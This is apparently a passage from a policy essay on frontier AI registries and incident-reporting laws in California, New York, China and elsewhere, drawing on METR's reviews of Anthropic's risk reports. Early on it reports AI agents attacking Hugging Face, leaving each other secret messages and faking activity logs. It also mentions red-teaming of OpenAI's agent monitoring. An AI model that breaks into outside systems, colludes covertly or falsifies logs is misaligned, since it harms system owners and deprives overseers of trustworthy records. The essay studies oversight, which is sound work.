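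More evidence of deception came out later. The research organisation METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. A deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services had already told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", and the office later defended the law's narrow scope.

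Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't know whether an incident shows deception or a higher risk until someone investigates it, and reports are supposed to prompt that investigation. The required report gives only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use. A regulator would not learn how the company detected the problem, how long it took to regain control, or whether there were earlier warnings.

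They propose reporting any incident that is unexpected, that reveals advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that exposes a security failure. This would produce more reports, many about events that turn out to be minor. To limit the burden, they suggest periodic reports for less urgent cases and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. They also warn that if a duty to report depends only on a company's own risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, the company has a reason to do a weak one or none.

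The EU's voluntary code might have led to a report, because its category for cybersecurity breaches does not depend on anyone being injured. The public learned of the hack because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed other cases of agents breaking into outside systems, and California's SB 53 did not cover those either.

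No incident report under SB 53 is publicly known, but the reports are confidential, so some could exist. The state must start publishing anonymised yearly summaries in January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The state's attorney general is investigating the hack.

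The published documents have had more visible use. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of departing from its own safety framework when it released a coding model. The group also accused OpenAI of failing to publish promised risk assessments for later models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

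### New York's list of companies

New York comes closest to a compulsory American registry, but it will list companies rather than models. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

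The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. This should make it easy to notice if a well-known developer is missing, but the list will not show what any developer has built or who uses it.

Failure to register costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is about 0.07% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for counting as large. The attorney general can seek much larger penalties for other breaches, such as a company failing to report an incident or violating its own framework.

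New York's law otherwise mostly follows California's. The largest developers publish frameworks, all frontier developers publish reports on new models, and the state keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred, so they can't delay the deadline by waiting for certainty. New York uses the same four categories of incident as California, so a repeat of the Hugging Face hack might not be reportable there either. The new oversight office can add reporting requirements by regulation, which may be quicker than amending the law.

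Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November. The oversight office had made its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general has since announced a separate enforcement unit. The duties have not begun, so there is no record of use yet.

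Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, with the same definition of a critical safety incident. A company that operates in all three states might send the same confidential report to three offices, none of which sees what the others receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

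### Could Washington override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's aim of avoiding "50 discordant" state standards. An executive order can't overturn a state law. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress, and in September 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

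California and New York can both let companies follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's incident reporting rules, if the federal rules are at least as strict. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats the state laws as a source of evidence for federal policy. It describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to verify their claims. The Hugging Face case suggests that these ways of verifying claims still need work.

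### China's filings

China's filings come closer to a list of deployments. Since March 2022, the country has required providers of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. The regulator keeps the self-assessment private but publishes lists of the algorithms, the companies behind them and the products that use them.

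Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. A company must do a security assessment and make a filing if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules set no computing threshold, so a small company's chatbot may need a filing while a powerful model that a laboratory uses only internally does not. The regulator reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

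Another 105 applications had gone through a lighter registration for products that run on a model someone else has already filed. Applications must display their model's name and filing number, so the regulator could trace at least some of the products built on a filed model that turned out to be faulty. None of the Western laws described here creates a similar public link between models and products.

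China designed this system largely to control content. Providers who find illegal content must remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The published lists don't include error rates or accidents, so they are no better than the Dutch register for spotting a system that treats people unfairly.

### Proposals for registries

In July 2023 the legal scholars Gillian Hadfield and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They worried that governments did not know which large models existed or what those models could do. Developers would disclose this information to the government, mostly in confidence. The registry was meant to let governments detect powerful models early enough to regulate them, but it would not have recorded who used each model.

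Hadfield developed the idea further with McKernon, Glasser and Cheng in *AI Model Registries* (2024). They wanted developers to register a model's size, architecture, training data and computing power, along with test results. They would enforce this mainly by requiring other businesses to use only registered models. A cloud company or bank would have its own reason to check the registry, and an unregistered model would lose customers even if no inspector noticed it. This enforcement would work less well for models that people can download and run privately.

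Another proposal covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each running instance, such as a single chat session, which would be more detailed than a list of deployments. Anyone who dealt with an agent could look up who was responsible for it and whether similar systems had caused incidents. The identifier is meant to help investigators find the right company and users find someone who could shut down a faulty agent.

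Agent identifiers might have shortened the five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's. But agents that fake their own logs might also remove an identifier, so the identifier would have to come from infrastructure they can't alter. Even then, it would help only after an agent had reached someone else's system.

### New measures in late 2026

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)).

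The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would widen incident reporting, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on them, but the main recommendations do not include her registry of models. California is instead setting up a registry of AI auditors under the law AB 1405. It will help people find an auditor and hold auditors to common standards, but it won't show which models or deployments exist.

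The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. These alerts could reach governments that have no reporting law of their own. But the Call sets no deadlines, and although OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

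Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined stricter legislation the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and allow evaluators to work inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. To enforce this, officials would need to know about training runs and internal models before release, which New York's list of companies will not cover. The plan concerns how companies build models, so a government would still need a separate list of where people use them.

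## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI registries, and which do not?

Frontier AI registries would probably share the main weakness of government registers, which is that the organisation responsible for a system writes the entry and tends to leave out the most revealing facts. Missing systems should be less of a problem, at least for released models, because few companies can build frontier models. But a list of where people use those models would probably have as many gaps as the government registers.

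The best recent evidence on how frontier developers describe their own systems comes from the research organisation METR. In 2026 it reviewed parts of two long reports by Anthropic on the risks of its own models. These reports are far more detailed than a registry entry would be, but a registry would rely on the same companies to describe the same systems accurately.

### Would the model be listed?

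Public bodies left many systems out of their registers, often because they had bought them from suppliers or had not realised that the rules applied. A company that has trained and released a frontier model could hardly omit it for either reason. The company also names, advertises and charges for the model, so a regulator could spot a missing entry by reading the news, which would not work for a municipality's fraud model.

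Unreleased models are much easier to miss. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a company can already be using a model to help build its successor while the public still knows only the previous generation. Missing these internal models can change what outsiders conclude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the latest internal models raised the estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

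Some registry designs would not require an entry for a model that never left the company. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), for example, proposes that developers register a model before public deployment. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face hack was unreleased. The EU's rules cover such models better because they count the computing power used in training.

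The public-sector lesson applies almost unchanged to deployments. Thousands of organisations would have to report, and some would not know that they use a frontier model, just as US tax officials did not know that their identity-checking supplier used AI. Developers could fill part of the gap. A company that runs a model on its own servers knows which customers it bills, so it could give a regulator a list of them. But if a customer resells the model inside its own software, the developer may not know which benefits offices use that software. It knows even less about the use of models that people download and run themselves.

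### Would the entry reveal the problem?

Even an accurate entry in a government register might not reveal a failure, because few entries gave error rates and many went out of date. Anthropic's August report is a good test of whether a frontier developer does better, because METR could compare the public version with a private one.

In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than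 "less than two".

The public sentence was literally consistent with a figure of 1.97. Similarly, the Dutch tax authority had correctly stated that an applicant's second nationality was not a reason for selection, while its model penalised people without Dutch nationality. A regulator who checked only whether each statement was true would have accepted both.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Developers who classify their own models, like Dutch agencies that rate their own algorithms, have an incentive to choose a lower rating because it brings fewer obligations.

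In May, an earlier review by METR (2026) had found more ordinary mistakes in Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe. Anthropic made that argument in its February report, relying partly on a small staff survey in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". Canada's questionnaire for government algorithms has a similar flaw by design, since it scores an unknown risk as low. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low, but only because of other evidence, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

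A developer can also be wrong about its own safeguards without knowing it. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed that a classifier (an automated filter) had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. McKernon and colleagues want developers to confirm or correct their registry entries twice a year. On that schedule, Anthropic would have confirmed a mistaken description of the filter at least once while the gap was open.

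Frontier developers keep far better records than public agencies, so the figures a regulator asks them for often exist. The Dutch police team that used iTrechter did not record what its hits led to, and the student grant agency had no data on students' origins. Anthropic, by contrast, could give METR benchmark scores, training metrics and figures on computing power and staff.

Even a good estimate needs to be reported with its uncertainty, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and that its benchmark-based estimate ranged from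 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. A registry that asked for a single figure would hide most of this uncertainty.

A developer's records are also least informative about failures in particular uses. Logs can show the answer a claimant received from a model, but usually not whether it was right under the country's benefit rules, or whether the claimant lost money by following it. The agency, the claimant or a court may be the only ones who know.

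### Would a capable reader see it?

Few people who could judge an entry in a government register seem to have read one and found it useful. Confidential filings would have even fewer readers, but those readers could see much more. In the earlier example, ten readers who each had a 10% chance of spotting a problem had a combined 65% chance. Two officials who each had a 40% chance, because they could ask for the underlying data, would do almost as well (64%). These figures are invented, but they suggest that a confidential registry could still catch problems if the officials are competent and the data are good.

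Competent reading takes a lot of work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. That is about half a year's work for one person, on one question at one company, so ten such assessments a year would need about six full-time staff. New York's new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026.

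METR also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. It took no payment and kept control of its methods and conclusions, but the company could decline individual requests for data and redact non-public information. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. It reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. A national audit office with a legal right to see documents is in a stronger position.

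Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers speed up. This is a better argument than most agencies have for hiding a hit rate, especially if you worry that AI is advancing too fast. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the assessment at all. He also suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full version.

The argument is much weaker against showing officials the evidence in confidence. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted assessment, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity may justify not publishing material but does not rule out sharing it privately, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

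METR has so far seen more of Anthropic's evidence than the MPs have, because the company chose to share it. Supporters of frontier registries often assume that a regulator can demand what the public can't see, but a registry would improve on voluntary access only if the law let officials ask follow-up questions and required the company to answer them.

### Would someone with power act?

In several of the public-sector cases, people knew about the failure for years before anyone stopped it. A frontier developer can act faster, at least technically, because it can often undo a faulty model update for every customer at once. Dutch municipalities that each run their own fraud model would have to fix each one separately.

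A registry could also help a regulator or a claimant's lawyer take legal action. McKernon and colleagues compare it to company registration, which names someone who can receive legal papers on the company's behalf. This would help more with small or foreign companies than with well-known developers, which are already easy to locate.

A company that can act quickly may still be unwilling to, because it may have to choose between a safer system and a more profitable one, much as the DWP had to weigh fairness against savings from fraud checks. White told the committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and described the steps the company has since taken as voluntary. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring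 system* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR has not checked this.

Governments are still working out their own role. In September, Chi Onwurah, the chair of another committee, wrote to the UK's AI minister to ask which reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face hack and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, 2026). If an MP who specialises in technology has to ask who must report what, an official who finds something alarming in a registry may not know what to do with it either.

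### A faulty update at forty benefits offices

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of instrument matters. Forty agencies use the same frontier model in chatbots that answer claimants' questions. Together they handle 50,000 questions a month about how part-time earnings affect disability benefits. On 1 March the developer updates the model under the same name, and the share of wrong answers to these questions rises from 2% to 6%.

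Nationwide, wrong answers rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a month. Some claimants follow the wrong advice, fail to report earnings, and learn of the mistake only when the agency demands repayment about six months later. By the end of August, the update has caused 12,000 additional wrong answers, and almost nobody has complained.

Suppose one wrong answer in 50 eventually leads to a complaint. From September, total complaints rise from 20 a month to 60, which anyone counting them would easily notice. But each agency's complaints rise only from one every two months to three every two months. Even before the update, an agency would have had two or more complaints in about one month out of eleven, so a single bad month would not look unusual. The Dutch lawyers who defended students against the grant agency had much the same problem until journalists added up their cases.

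| Instrument | What it would reveal | When | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model registry with entries confirmed every January and July | Who developed the model, and perhaps the new version's general test scores | By July | The wrong answers, and who received them |
| Deployment registry | Which forty agencies use the model, and for what | At once, if the list is up to date | That anything is wrong |
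| Duty to report incidents, including financial harm | A rise in complaints about one model across many agencies | From September | Harm that claimants never notice or never connect with the chatbot |
| Outside audit that tests benefit questions | The change from 2% to 6% | On the day of the update if the auditor tests every new version, otherwise perhaps years later | Errors on subjects the auditor did not test |

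The model registry does worst at catching this failure. The new version's general scores could even have improved, because a model can get better at mathematics and worse at one country's benefit rules. The entry might not mention this version, because McKernon and colleagues would let developers save work by updating information only for the most capable models in a family, and a benefits office could well be using a cheaper one.

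The incident duty in the table is also broader than California's or New York's, which probably wouldn't require anyone to report wrong advice about benefits. McKernon and colleagues point to medicine as a wider model. Health professionals, consumers and manufacturers can report harm from medical devices to the US Food and Drug Administration, including what happened to the patient. The agency also keeps a database that identifies each device by name, model and version. The benefits example needs both the reports and the database, because sixty complaints about "the chatbot" would not show that they all began with the same update.

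Testing is the only method that could catch the failure before it harmed anyone. If an auditor put the same 500 questions to both versions, the old one would get about 10 wrong and the new one about 30, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. The forty agencies could run this test themselves and share the work of writing the questions. Someone would still have to think of asking about part-time earnings, just as someone in Amsterdam would have had to think of testing for bias against parents.

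Once the fault is known, the deployment registry is the most useful of the four. A regulator could warn all forty agencies that day instead of asking every public body in the country which model it uses. If the developer or the agencies had kept the conversations, they could search them for the affected answers and contact claimants before more repayment demands went out. Dutch parents had no such help, partly because the tax authority kept poor records of how it had chosen them.

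### Should governments start with a thin registry?

McKernon and colleagues make the main case for starting with a minimal registry. It would require no licence and set no safety standards, and developers would mostly report facts they already have. Governments would know which models exist and who is responsible for them, and could base later rules on those facts. Officials would also gain experience with the technology. Filling in the form might make developers think harder about their models, though this is as unproven for them as for Dutch civil servants.

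This plan would cost little, and the failure of government registers to expose harm is only a limited objection to it, because a regulator's private list has a different purpose. Even without error rates, an official can use the list to find out whom to call after an incident, and an auditor can use it to help choose which model to examine.

The comparisons with other industries support a registry with inspectors. McKernon and colleagues mention the US list of products containing nuclear material and the national database of organisations that handle certain dangerous substances. The nuclear regulator regularly inspects manufacturers. For the dangerous substances, officials use inspections to confirm what handlers report, and they run background checks on key people. An AI registry without such checks would be more like the Dutch algorithm register.

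This difference is the first reason to think a thin registry would mislead people. Peljto and colleagues sort the criticisms of government registers into problems of scope, information and effectiveness. A model registry could do well on scope, by listing nearly every released model, and still contain almost no information about harm. People might mistake a complete list for real oversight. Britain's Independent Monitoring Authority has already been partly reassured just by the existence of the DWP model's register entry.

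The proposed rule that businesses may use only registered models could make this worse. It is a clever way to find unregistered models, but it could also make registration look like regulatory approval. After the faulty update in the example, each of the forty agencies could truthfully say that it had used a registered model, and a claimant would reasonably assume that someone had tested it.

Das and Guha add that documentation can limit what people scrutinise as well as make scrutiny possible. If the form asks about computing power and biological weapons, officials will probably spend their time on those subjects. They may be right to, since such risks could be far larger than wrong advice about benefits. But a government that also wants to protect claimants would need the list of deployments and some way to collect complaints. Extra fields in the model registry would be a poor substitute.

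A thin registry seems worth having if the regulator can demand more information, has staff to read it, and doesn't present the list to the public as evidence of safety. Without those conditions, it would mostly record what the companies have already announced.

Entries should also state who outside the company has checked them and on what terms. For example, METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report on very different terms. For one part, METR had extensive confidential data, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR learned. For the other, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed this second review but asked for no redactions. A registry that described both parts as "externally reviewed" would hide that only one review used the underlying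 data.
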